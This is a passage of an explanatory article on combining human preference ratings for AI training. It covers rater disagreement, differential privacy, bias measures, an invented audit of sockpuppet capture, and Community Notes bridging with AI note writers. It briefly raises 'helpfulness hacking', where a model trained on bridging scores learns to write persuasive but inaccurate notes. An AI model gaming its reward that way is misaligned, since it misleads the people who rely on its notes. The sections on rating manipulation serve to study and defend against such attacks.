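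The formal guarantee requires far more data. Under its formula, reaching 95% confidence about one comparison from that simulation takes about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 single votes. A developer would have to pool similar prompts to get close to those numbers.

These simulations used no human raters, and real raters may break two of the simulations' assumptions. Raters who remember their earlier answer may repeat it to look consistent, which would make lasting disagreement seem larger than it is. Those with no preference may click the longer reply instead of choosing at random, which would make even the estimate of the average leaning wrong. Saravanan and colleagues also warn that a high τ doesn't prove that people hold different values, because some raters may read the instructions differently.

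### Predicting what one rater would say

If each rating carries a pseudonym, a developer can model each rater separately as well as measure disagreement. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this for hate speech and emotions. Both of their datasets give each rater a pseudonym. The Gab Hate Corpus has 86,529 judgements by 18 raters on 27,665 social media posts, and GoEmotions has 82 raters.

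Majority labels can make consistent people look inconsistent. If two groups of three raters each judge a different post containing the same insult, one majority may call its post hateful and the other may call its post harmless, although no rater changed their mind. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues avoided this by training a language model with a separate output for each rater. The outputs shared the same internal representation of the text, so the model could learn each person's labels separately without a whole model being trained for each rater.

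They then took the majority of the predicted labels, which did as well as or better than training on majority labels across seven tasks. The spread of the predictions also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty, so it could help decide when to send a post to a human moderator.

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of people's ratings of text. The algorithms predicted each person's missing ratings from that person's other ratings and everyone else's. They were most accurate for people who tended to agree with the other raters.

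The squared error rose by about 0.025 of the scale's squared range for each standard deviation by which a rater disagreed more than others in the same dataset (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a 100-point scale, that adds 250 to the squared error, which would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

Surprisingly, the algorithms were not reliably better at predicting people who had supplied more ratings. The estimated effect was 0.001 per standard deviation, with a confidence interval that included zero. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who want privacy may lose little accuracy by sharing less, but they compared different people and did not test the effect of removing anyone's data. Their method also needed at least one training rating from each person.

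The finding about unpopular opinions has two possible explanations. The algorithms may rely heavily on the crowd's answers and so mispredict people who consistently disagree with it, or the people who disagree with everyone may include many who click carelessly and whom no algorithm could predict. Repeated answers from the same person could help distinguish these cases. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models could write guidelines that increase agreement. That might reduce confusion about the task, but it could also teach raters to suppress the differences that individual models are meant to preserve.

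### Hiding the answer instead of the person

Removing identifiers doesn't guarantee privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks a chatbot about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The prompt contains no name, but the details together could identify the writer. Attaching a pseudonym to the ratings increases the risk, because anyone who recognises the writer can also find everything else that person rated.

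Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a person from the result of training. A training method M meets this standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible results,

P( M(D) ∈ O ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) ∈ O ) + δ.

A small ε means the record hardly changes the chance of any outcome. The term δ, usually tiny, allows for rare exceptions. The "record" can be a single choice, a choice with its prompt and replies, or everything one person submitted. Much work on RLHF protects only the choice. Cho and Sun argue that this suits paid annotators who judge public prompts, but that ordinary users need protection for the prompts and replies too.

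Randomised response, a simple method from 1960s survey research, protects a rater's choice by having the rater's device sometimes reverse the answer before sending it. The developer never learns for certain what the rater chose, even if it knows the rater's name. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, call this local privacy. Under central privacy, the developer sees the true answers and adds noise during training.

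The device keeps the true answer with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 1),

which is 73% when ε is 1. If raters prefer the gentle reply 60 to 40, the developer receives 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27, or about 55%, in its favour. Taken at face value, this cuts the reward gap from 0.41 to 0.19. A developer who knows the rate of reversal can undo the shrinkage on average, as Wu and colleagues do when they fit the reward model, but the estimate becomes noisier. The effective sample size falls to

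n · ( (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1) )².

With ε at 1, the effective number of ratings is 0.21n, so the developer needs about 4.7 times as many ratings for the same precision. A large crowd can supply that many, but twenty comparisons about a rare illness would be only as informative as about four.

### When the guarantee covers everything one person submits

Protecting each choice separately is not enough if a person makes hundreds of them, because the small amounts of information each one gives away add up. To cover m choices by the same person with randomised response, the device has to divide ε by m. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how badly this works when m is large. The formulas above give these figures:

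| Ratings per person | Answers kept, ε = 1 | Ratings needed, ε = 1 | Answers kept, ε = 8 | Ratings needed, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 times as many | over 99.9% | about the same |
| 10 | 52.5% | about 400 times | 69% | 6.9 times |
| 50 | 50.5% | about 10,000 times | 54% | about 157 times |

Asking people for more ratings can therefore leave a developer with less information. If ε is 1 and 1,000 people give one rating each, their answers are worth about 214 ordinary ratings. If they give ten each, the 10,000 answers are worth only about 25 ordinary ratings.

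A differential privacy guarantee that covers each person's whole record also limits that person's influence on the model. Suppose that, without one rater's data, training has a 10% chance of producing a model that favours the blunt reply. With ε at 1, and leaving out δ, that rater can raise the chance to at most 27%, whether they submit ten ratings or ten thousand. With ε at 0.1, the limit is 11%. The guarantee therefore protects against manipulation as well as snooping, although for someone with thirty accounts, the ε that sets the limit is multiplied by thirty.

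The same limit applies to small groups, except that the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε) for k people. With ε at 0.1, five raters acting together could raise the 10% chance to at most about 16%. This holds for five saboteurs and for the five students in the pool who need to hear about Pell Grants, and a larger ε loosens the limit for both. At ε = 8, the factor for a single person is already about 3,000, so the formal limit restricts very little.

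Zhang, Lei and colleagues propose adding noise during training instead of reversing answers. At each step their method:

1. Draws a batch of users and, for each one, averages the changes to the reward model that the user's ratings call for.
2. Checks whether most of these averages lie close together, and stops training if they don't.
3. Drops users whose average is far from those of at least half the batch, and keeps some borderline users at random.
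4. Averages the rest, adds noise and updates the reward model.

Averaging each person's ratings smooths out random clicks, so honest users with similar tastes end up close together. The closer they are, the less any one of them can shift the group's average and the less noise the method has to add.

The theory behind this method assumes that everyone's ratings come from the same preferences. When they don't, the rule for dropping outliers can remove a minority. Suppose two groups of users want clearly different changes, and users within each group want nearly the same one. Under the algorithm's thresholds, ignoring noise in the check, training stops if the smaller group makes up more than about 11% of the batch and otherwise continues without that group. It isn't known how often real groups are that distinct, but the risk resembles the one from filters that drop raters who disagree with the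 rest.

The experiments used two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. For a summarisation task, 1,800 simulated users contributed 50 comparisons each. GPT-4 judged summaries from the trained model against those from the model before preference training. The private Gemma model won 63% of the time with ε at 8 but only 39% with ε at 3, so preference training had made it worse at that setting. At both settings, the method beat three other ways of protecting whole records, but every method won less than 50% of the time when ε was 3.

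With 50 ratings per user, the method added about a quarter as much noise as a standard alternative at ε = 8, but practically the same amount at ε = 1. So the tests show useful training only at a setting where the formal privacy guarantee is weak. More users would help, since each person's share of the average shrinks as the batch grows.

Cho and Sun limit the loss in performance from noise in another way, by adding it only while training the reward model. They then use the finished reward model to choose among responses that the original language model writes. This step needs no further noise because it doesn't use the raters' data again. On HH data, their method did better than earlier private methods at every level of privacy they tried. However, it protects one record at a time, so it doesn't limit the total influence of a person who submits many.

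### Names, pseudonyms or no identifier

The choice of identifier determines which of these methods a developer can use later.

| | Verified names | Pseudonyms | No identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure lasting disagreement | Yes, from linked ratings | Yes, from linked ratings | No |
| Model individual raters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cap or delete one person's ratings | Yes | Yes, for each account | No |
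| Notice one person behind several accounts | Usually | Only from similar behaviour | No |
| Effect of a leak | Exposes people directly | One revealing prompt can expose a whole record | A revealing prompt can expose its writer |

Pseudonyms give a developer nearly everything needed to study disagreement among raters. Names add little to the statistics and mainly help stop people from opening extra accounts. An outside company could provide that protection by checking identities and issuing one pseudonym per person, so the developer would not need to hold the names.

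A developer who finds even pseudonyms too risky can keep less information about which ratings came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues' correction needs only pairs of ratings by the same person, so a random tag shared by two ratings would be enough, and nobody could use the tags to build a long record of one person's ratings. Saravanan and colleagues likewise propose collecting repeated answers from a small subset of raters while the rest stay anonymous.

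A developer needs rater identifiers to limit each account's ratings, compare each person's repeated answers, and count how many different people judged each topic. The developer must do these checks before deleting the identifiers and cannot repeat them afterward. If the developer later learns that one contractor copied a chatbot's choices for six months, it will have no way to find those ratings.

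## How to measure bias in aggregated feedback

A developer who has kept a pseudonym on every rating can check whose answers the merged labels resemble. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which one of the spam filters described earlier also used:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if a rater always matches the merged label and 0 if they match it only as often as expected by chance. Suppose a rater picks the gentle reply half the time, and half the merged labels favour it too. They would match on 50% of items by chance. If they match on 70%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4.

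Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, applied this to eight yes-or-no tasks on hate speech, sentiment and emotion. They gave each item the label that at least half its raters chose, then calculated each rater's kappa with those labels. For joy, the merged label matched most raters about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3, and so did roughly a third of the 1,481 people who rated sentiment.

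Only the sentiment data included raters' backgrounds. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Kappa did not differ significantly by gender or politics. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.27. The published test also implies 2,390 scores from 1,481 raters, which would weaken the evidence if some people were counted more than once.

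A high kappa can be misleading when few people rate each item, because each rater's own vote helps decide the label. If three people rate every item by tossing a coin, each one matches the majority 75% of the time and has a kappa of 0.5. Comparing each person with a label built from the other raters' votes removes this effect. A low kappa can come from carelessness or from a sincere minority view. If all groups make the same mistake, they will all agree well with the mistaken label.

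Later studies compare groups more directly. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected ratings of harm in AI-generated images and measured how much members of a group agreed with one another and with outsiders. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) trained models on each group's safety labels and on the majority's. Most groups consistently labelled as unsafe some content that the majority had labelled safe.

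In that study, women, white people, graduates and Gen Z differed least from the majority label, and each was the largest group in its category. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, concludes that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. Both findings can be true if the majority label follows the largest groups in the rater pool. Those may be white men on many projects, but this study had more women than men.

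### Comparing a reward model with a survey

Agreement scores describe the labels, but a reward model trained on them may have different leanings. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) treats the reward model as if it were answering an opinion poll. The analyst needs a reward model they can run and a survey that reports answers by group, but doesn't need the original ratings.

For each survey question q, the reward model scores every possible answer c, and a formula turns the scores into shares:

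P(c | q) = exp( r(q, c) ) / Σ exp( r(q, c′) ),

where the sum runs over all the answers c′. The analyst then compares these shares with a group's real answers:

alignment = average over questions of [ 1 − D(model, group) / D_max ]

D is the distance between the two sets of shares, and D_max is the largest value it can take. For answers with a natural order, such as "never" to "always", Yang uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's shares would have to move along the scale to match the group's. For answers without an order, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

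Yang tested seven open reward models. Alignment with all PRISM participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending mostly on the model. The ranking of groups by alignment varied less between models. On questions from Pew surveys of Americans, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, and was higher for income (0.91) and political party (0.83) than for education (0.42) or ethnicity (0.30). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt did little to bring the scores closer to that group's views.

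A weakness of the formula is that it depends on how widely a model spreads its scores. In an invented example with four ordered answers, one model gives every answer the same score, while a second ranks the answers exactly as the group does, with scores of 6, 4, 2 and 0.

| Answer | Group | Model with no opinion | Model with the group's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 25% | 86% |
| Second | 30% | 25% | 12% |
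| Third | 20% | 25% | 2% |
| Fourth | 10% | 25% | under 1% |
| Alignment with the group | | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The model that favors no answer appears better aligned. Dividing the second model's scores by four would raise its alignment to 0.97 without changing which answer scores highest. Some of the gap between 0.73 and 0.93 could therefore come from the scale of the scores. Models with nearly flat scores will also tend to match whichever groups have the most evenly spread opinions, so several of them could rank the groups similarly without sharing any political leaning.

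Yang argues that the ranking of answers determines the result of training. That is true for best-of-N sampling, but under a KL penalty the gaps between scores also matter.

*EVALUESTEER* (2025) had reward models choose between responses that expressed different values, and found that they systematically favoured secular and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues found the same preference in language models' own replies. These results are hard to reconcile with a special affinity for the less educated American South, but the studies used different questions and measures.

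Neither test can show where a leaning comes from. It could come from the raters, the way the developer merged their answers, or the language model the reward model was built on. Giving the raters the same survey would help, because any difference between their answers and the reward model's must come from something other than the raters' opinions. Yang's models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

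### Separating the item, the rater and the group

Some raters give higher scores than others. In the aesthetic ratings reported in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one annotator's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. If a harsh rater judges most of the blunt replies, blunt replies will look unpopular.

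A multilevel model separates these influences by splitting each rating into parts:

rating of item j by rater i = overall average + group effect + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here uᵢ is how generous rater i is compared with others in the same group, vⱼ is how well item j scores across all raters, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder. The analyst estimates how much u, v and ε each vary. For yes-or-no choices, the same parts add up to log-odds instead of a score.

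This requires several ratings per person, several raters per item, and an identifier that links each person's ratings. The group effect is hard to interpret if groups judge different material, as they did in PRISM.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) fitted models of this kind to several sets of safety ratings. Adding demographic information improved the fit for all but two datasets, though it explained only about 5% of the variation between raters on average. Most of the variation was between people with similar backgrounds. So a developer who balances a pool by age, gender and ethnicity may still have an unusual set of raters.

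The model also gives the right margin of error. If the same K raters judge all N items, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_item / N + σ²_rater / K + σ²_rest / (N × K).

Suppose the three variances are 1, 0.25 and 0.5, and five people each rate 1,000 items. The standard error is 0.23 points, but an analyst who treated the 5,000 ratings as coming from 5,000 people would report 0.03. Collecting ten times as many items hardly reduces the true standard error, because the second term shrinks only when there are more raters. Increasing the number of raters from five to 40 reduces the standard error to 0.09.

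### How many ratings each item needs

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied the related problem of how many ratings it takes to tell which of two AI systems comes closer to human judgement. Few datasets have enough ratings per item to test this directly, so they fitted statistical distributions to real ratings and simulated the rest. They simulated one system that answered just as the human pool did and another that answered slightly differently, then checked how often a standard test would detect the difference.

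With 1,000 items, at least 25 ratings per item were needed to reach significance when systems were compared by mean absolute error, the average gap between a system's mean score on an item and the human mean. Developers commonly collect three to five ratings per item. On a fixed budget, collecting more ratings per item worked better for mean absolute error, while rating more items worked better for counting the items on which each system came closer to the human ratings.

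Homan and colleagues treated each item's ratings as if they came from a new group of people. The same four researchers dropped this assumption in a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). They resampled real ratings, keeping track of who gave each one, and altered 30% of one system's answers at random. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that produced a significant result on mean absolute error, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that total.

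| Dataset | How the researchers drew raters | Best number per item | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Separately for each item | 40 | 1,000 |
| DICES-350 | Same raters for every item | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stanford toxicity | Separately for each item | 9 | 500 |
| Stanford toxicity | Same raters within each batch of items | 20 | 1,000 |

Tracking raters raised the best number for DICES-350 from 40 to 100, as the variance formula would suggest. Pandita and colleagues tried no more than 100, so the real optimum may be higher. When they altered only 20% of the answers, the best number rose from 80 to 100 and the total from 1,000 to 2,500.

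These numbers aren't a general recommendation. A thousand ratings at 100 per item cover only ten conversations, too few to represent everything people ask a chatbot. On the toxicity data, one rating per item worked best when the researchers scored systems by accuracy against the most common label. Homan and colleagues also warn that their test estimates sampling error and does not detect an unrepresentative pool.

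### Asking which replies are acceptable

When 60 of 100 raters choose the gentle reply about the brother's loan, a developer can't tell from the count whether they would also have accepted the blunt one. To find out, the developer can ask raters to approve every reply they find acceptable.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in Malaysia in *Hidden Consensus*. They illustrate the idea with a question about the year of independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963. A method that picks only one answer would discard another that many people consider valid.

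Twenty participants judged replies to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt, along with three replies by different language models. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies won approval from two or more of the three people. Picking a single winner also exaggerated the differences between the replies:

| Reply position | Prompts where it was the single winner | Prompts where most raters accepted it |
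|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 |
| B | 36 | 80 |
| C | 14 | 73 |

However, 44 prompts had no unique winner, so some of A's apparent lead may come from how the researchers broke ties.

The 79% figure is also close to what independent judgements would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If each judgement had an independent 65% chance of approval, at least two of three people would accept a given reply 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such replies. The result therefore shows that people often accept several replies, but it is not evidence that each reply appealed to a distinct cultural viewpoint. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, though Chua and colleagues present them as illustrations.

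The study included 20 people, too few to estimate what Malaysians think. The researchers chose value-laden prompts and asked the language models for replies with different stances. This probably made multiple approvals more common than on ordinary prompts. Random assignment could have made them less common, since some participants judged regional issues they knew little about.

Even so, a developer could use approval ratings to measure how much harm majority amplification does. If nearly all of the 40 raters who prefer the blunt reply also accept the gentle one, a model that always writes gentle replies does them little harm. The harm is greater if most of them reject the gentle reply, because the model never gives those raters a reply they accept.

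### Asking the same person again

These methods all assume that a click reflects a preference, but some raters may have had none. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a person gives consistent answers in four situations:

- The same item appears again later.
- The item returns in different words with the same meaning.
- The two replies swap places.
- Different items raise the same underlying value.

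In PRISM, one participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a standard chatbot greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, one person scored a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, about 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points on the 100-point scale.

The researchers also examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency and judged the cause from the content, 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of the share of all ratings that are meaningless.

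Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not fully explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. Demographics, ideology and personality explained little of it, so a developer could not simply use those traits to recruit more consistent raters. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

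Raters can be consistent without answering the same question. One may take "helpful" to mean "kind", while another takes it to mean "informative". Interviews, or a statistical comparison of how groups respond to each item, would be more likely to reveal this difference than a consistency check.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how stable people's choices between two replies are. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. If every choice were between two options, that rate would fit people who pick their favourite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). It would fit equally well if 36% of choices were fixed and the rest were coin tosses. Choices that people had called "slightly better" were less stable, and the researchers left them out of their later tests.

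People can be more consistent when they judge similarity than when they choose which response they prefer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators how similar two responses were, then showed them some pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay. No repeated score differed from the first by more than one point on a five-point scale. Staying within one point is a looser standard than choosing the same response twice, but the result suggests that unstable preferences don't always come from careless raters.

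*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their choices are switched. Fifty people compared chatbot replies and explained their choices. On four of the comparisons, the explanation page presented the reply each person had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to object in 91% of these cases, and some defended the rejected reply in detail.

This suggests that asking raters to explain a choice may not confirm that they made it for a reason. It is weaker evidence that the choices were arbitrary, because the page didn't show the two replies side by side. Participants may have had a real preference but forgotten which reply they had preferred, or trusted the website over their own memory.

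Wu also found that a reward model's accuracy, a common quality check, can fail to reveal bad labels. Randomly reversing 10% of the labels in HH reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected replies was more sensitive. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the gap in a small model, and reversing 33% halved it in a larger one. When half the labels were reversed, best-of-N sampling with the reward model did no better than picking replies at random. The model's scores still rose as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working.

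### Auditing an invented dataset

Suppose a chatbot writes gentle replies 93% of the time when users ask for help refusing a request, up from 50% before preference training. The developer trained it on 2,000 prompts, each with a gentle reply, a blunt reply and five ratings. The 10,000 ratings came from 200 pseudonymous accounts, and 66% favoured the gentle reply. The developer merged each set of five by majority vote and trained the policy with β at 0.5.

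To look for capture, the developer counts ratings by account. Ten accounts supplied 1,500 ratings and chose the gentle reply every time. They might belong to people who like gentle replies, so the developer checks test pairs in which the gentle reply answers the wrong question. Nearly everyone else rejects it, but these ten accounts still choose it. The payment platform confirms that payments to all ten go to one bank account. Without their ratings, 5,100 of the remaining 8,500 (60%) favour the gentle reply. Deleting votes until the result changed, as in the leaderboard study, would have shown that the outcome was fragile but not who was responsible.

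The developer next tests for a shared bias by randomly assigning the other 190 raters to two groups and giving both new pairs of the same kind. One group works as usual, and the other has to answer a question about each reply before choosing, to make them read carefully. Resampling panels of different sizes wouldn't reveal a shared bias, since every panel would contain it. The first group chooses the gentle reply 60% of the time, as before, and the second 52%. With 2,000 ratings in each group, chance could account for a difference of about 3 points, or somewhat more because each person gives several ratings. The 8-point difference counts as bias only if the developer decides that careful judgements are the ones to follow.

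Majority amplification shows up when the developer compares the share of gentle replies at each stage:

| Stage | Share favouring gentle replies | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Honest raters reading carefully | 52% | |
| Honest raters working as usual | 60% | Shared bias |
| All accounts | 66% | Capture |
| Majority label from five ratings | 78% | Merging |
| Trained model | 93% | Small β |

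The last two rows follow from the formulas for majority voting and the ideal policy, assuming that the split among raters is the same on every prompt. In a real audit, the developer would count the merged labels and sample the model's replies.

The table might suggest that capture matters little, because it adds only 6 points. But merging and optimisation also enlarge those 6 points, so the developer should work out what would happen after each repair:

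| Repair | Gentle replies from the trained model |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Remove the ten accounts | 82% |
| Have honest raters read carefully | 80% |
| Keep every rating and set β to 1 | 66% |
| All of these | 52% |

Removing the ten accounts lowers the final figure by 11 points. Ending the amplification makes the largest difference here, but the model then matches ratings that one person has distorted.

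If the developer had stored the ratings without identifiers, several of the tests would fail:

| Test | Result on anonymous data |
|---|---|
| Count ratings by account | Fails |
| Measure each rater's agreement with the merged label | Fails, though group averages are possible if ratings carry a group label |
| Separate rater effects from other variation | Fails |
| Compare one person's repeated answers | Fails, unless a tag links the two answers |
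| Compare a reward model with a survey | Works |
| Count how many people accept each reply | Works |
| Compare usual and careful reading | Works, but the ten accounts distort the result |
| Compare shares before and after training | Works, but starts from the distorted 66% |

If the ten accounts kept choosing the gentle reply, careful reading would lower the share in the anonymous data from 66% to about 59%. The developer would take 59% as the raters' considered view, when the true figure is 52%. The test pairs would still show that about 15% of answers favoured a reply to the wrong question, but the developer couldn't tell whether those answers came from one person with ten accounts or from 200 people who each occasionally lost concentration.

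## Aggregation rules that limit both capture and majority rule

The repairs in that audit still add up votes, so the side with more raters keeps the larger share of the model's replies. Other rules for combining the same ratings either reward agreement between people who usually disagree or set a separate target for each group of raters.

Bridging means rewarding items that people who usually disagree both rate well. Its best-known use is Community Notes, the successor to Birdwatch. X shows a contributor's note to everyone only if other contributors' ratings of it pass a test. An early version required at least 84% of a note's ratings to be favourable. Researchers warned that coordinated raters could abuse that test, and Twitter replaced it with the bridging algorithm that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*.

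### How Community Notes scores a note

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm predicts each one as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous rater u is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they are opposed. The note's score is the last term, iₙ, which is the part of its popularity that generosity and viewpoint can't explain.

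The algorithm estimates viewpoints from the pattern of past ratings, without using anyone's stated politics. But Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that these estimates closely match political leaning, with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right.

To fit the model, the algorithm minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

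Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The fit penalizes a note's score five times as heavily as its slant, so when either could explain why people liked a note, the fit tends to attribute its popularity to slant. The basic requirement for publication is a score above 0.4 and a slant between −0.5 and 0.5, according to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*.

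Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (viewpoint +1) judge two notes, and all are equally generous. The baseline μ is 0.17, the value Truong and colleagues obtained from X's real data.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 72 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 2 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| All raters who found it helpful | 74% | 65% |
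| Slant (fₙ) | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Score (iₙ) | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Note A has more votes, but X would publish only note B. For note A, the prediction has to be 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right. A slant of −0.4 accounts for the gap between the two sides, which leaves a score of 0.33. In this example, the score is just the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus the baseline. (The penalties hardly change it when a note has 100 ratings.)

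Extra votes from one side can't make a one-sided note win. If 800 more left-leaning raters joined and 90% of them liked note A, its overall approval would rise to 88%, but its score would still be 0.33.

A few raters can still block a note. Because each side's average counts equally, each of the 20 right-leaning raters has four times as much influence as a left-leaning one. Note B's score would have fallen below 0.4 if four of the right-leaning raters who liked it had called it unhelpful, whereas it would have taken 13 on the left. Someone with several accounts would therefore do the most damage by building up a rating history on the side with fewer raters.

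Ratings must be linked by account, but the algorithm doesn't need names or group labels, so it works with the aliases that Birdwatch introduced. It couldn't estimate anyone's viewpoint from anonymous ratings that can't be linked this way.

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter found that people with different political affiliations rated notes chosen by a bridging rule as helpful more often than notes chosen by a rule without bridging. Users who saw the bridging rule's notes on posts were also less likely to reshare those posts.

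Bridging would score the gentle and blunt replies about the brother's loan equally if each pleased only its own supporters, whether raters split 60–40 or 90–10 between them. A third reply that 70% of each side liked would score higher than both.

### Training AI on community feedback

A developer could use bridging scores as rewards. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose this for language models that write notes, and call it reinforcement learning from community feedback. Three of them worked on Community Notes at X. The developer would:

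1. Train a reward model to predict how different kinds of rater would judge a draft note.
2. Use those predictions to calculate the score iₙ that the note could expect.
3. Train the writing model to earn high expected scores.

In the example, an ordinary reward model trained on the pooled votes would favour note A, while this method would favour note B. People would still rate the finished notes and so decide which ones X shows.

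Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, which they call "helpfulness hacking", or settle on a single bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding some novelty, but they present a research agenda and don't test the method or this remedy. Heavy training would increase the risk of blandness, just as it increases majority amplification.

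AI systems already write many of the notes. X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest AI writer, which the platform's own team at SpaceXAI built. In June 2026, this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed as helpful. One of its two writing models had extra training on data about which notes people had found helpful, which is close to what Li and colleagues proposed.

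X lets AI writers submit more notes per day if they have a higher hit rate, which is the number of notes raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the total. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. An AI writer's reach therefore depends on approval across viewpoints rather than on raw votes.

The SpaceXAI writer also deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, after as few as three ratings if its prediction is confident enough. This saves raters' time, and the writer used only 22% of all ratings. But it gives a note's first few raters unusual power over whether anyone else gets to judge it.

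These are the platform's own figures, and they don't compare writers on equal terms because this AI writer picks posts where a note is likely to succeed. Human raters can only judge notes that have been written, so gaps in one system's coverage could matter. People currently fill some of those gaps, since 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

Li and Bakker ran an independent test between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared 1,614 notes published by their AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a 100-point scale, the AI notes scored about 10 points higher among centrist and left-leaning raters, and about 1 point higher among right-leaning raters.

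Only 13% of AI notes achieved helpful status, compared with 18% of human notes. The platform let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to appear later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. The penalty in the formula pulls a note's score towards zero, and it has a greater effect on notes with few ratings.

To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant advantage. The two groups no longer differed significantly in how many notes reached helpful status.

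Having people and AI work on notes together has worked less well so far. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which its Grok model drafts and then revises using contributors' ratings and suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found that only 1.8% of these notes had reached helpful status by early May, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones.

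The suggestions themselves helped, since the last version of a note generally scored higher than the first. A shortage of raters seems to be a large part of the problem. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 23 for a human note, and each revised version had to collect ratings from scratch. The people who did take part had made 936 ratings each on average, compared with 252 for other raters, and their viewpoints were more polarised. A bridging rule needs enough ratings on each item from both sides, and a large pool of contributors doesn't guarantee that.

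### Where bridging breaks down

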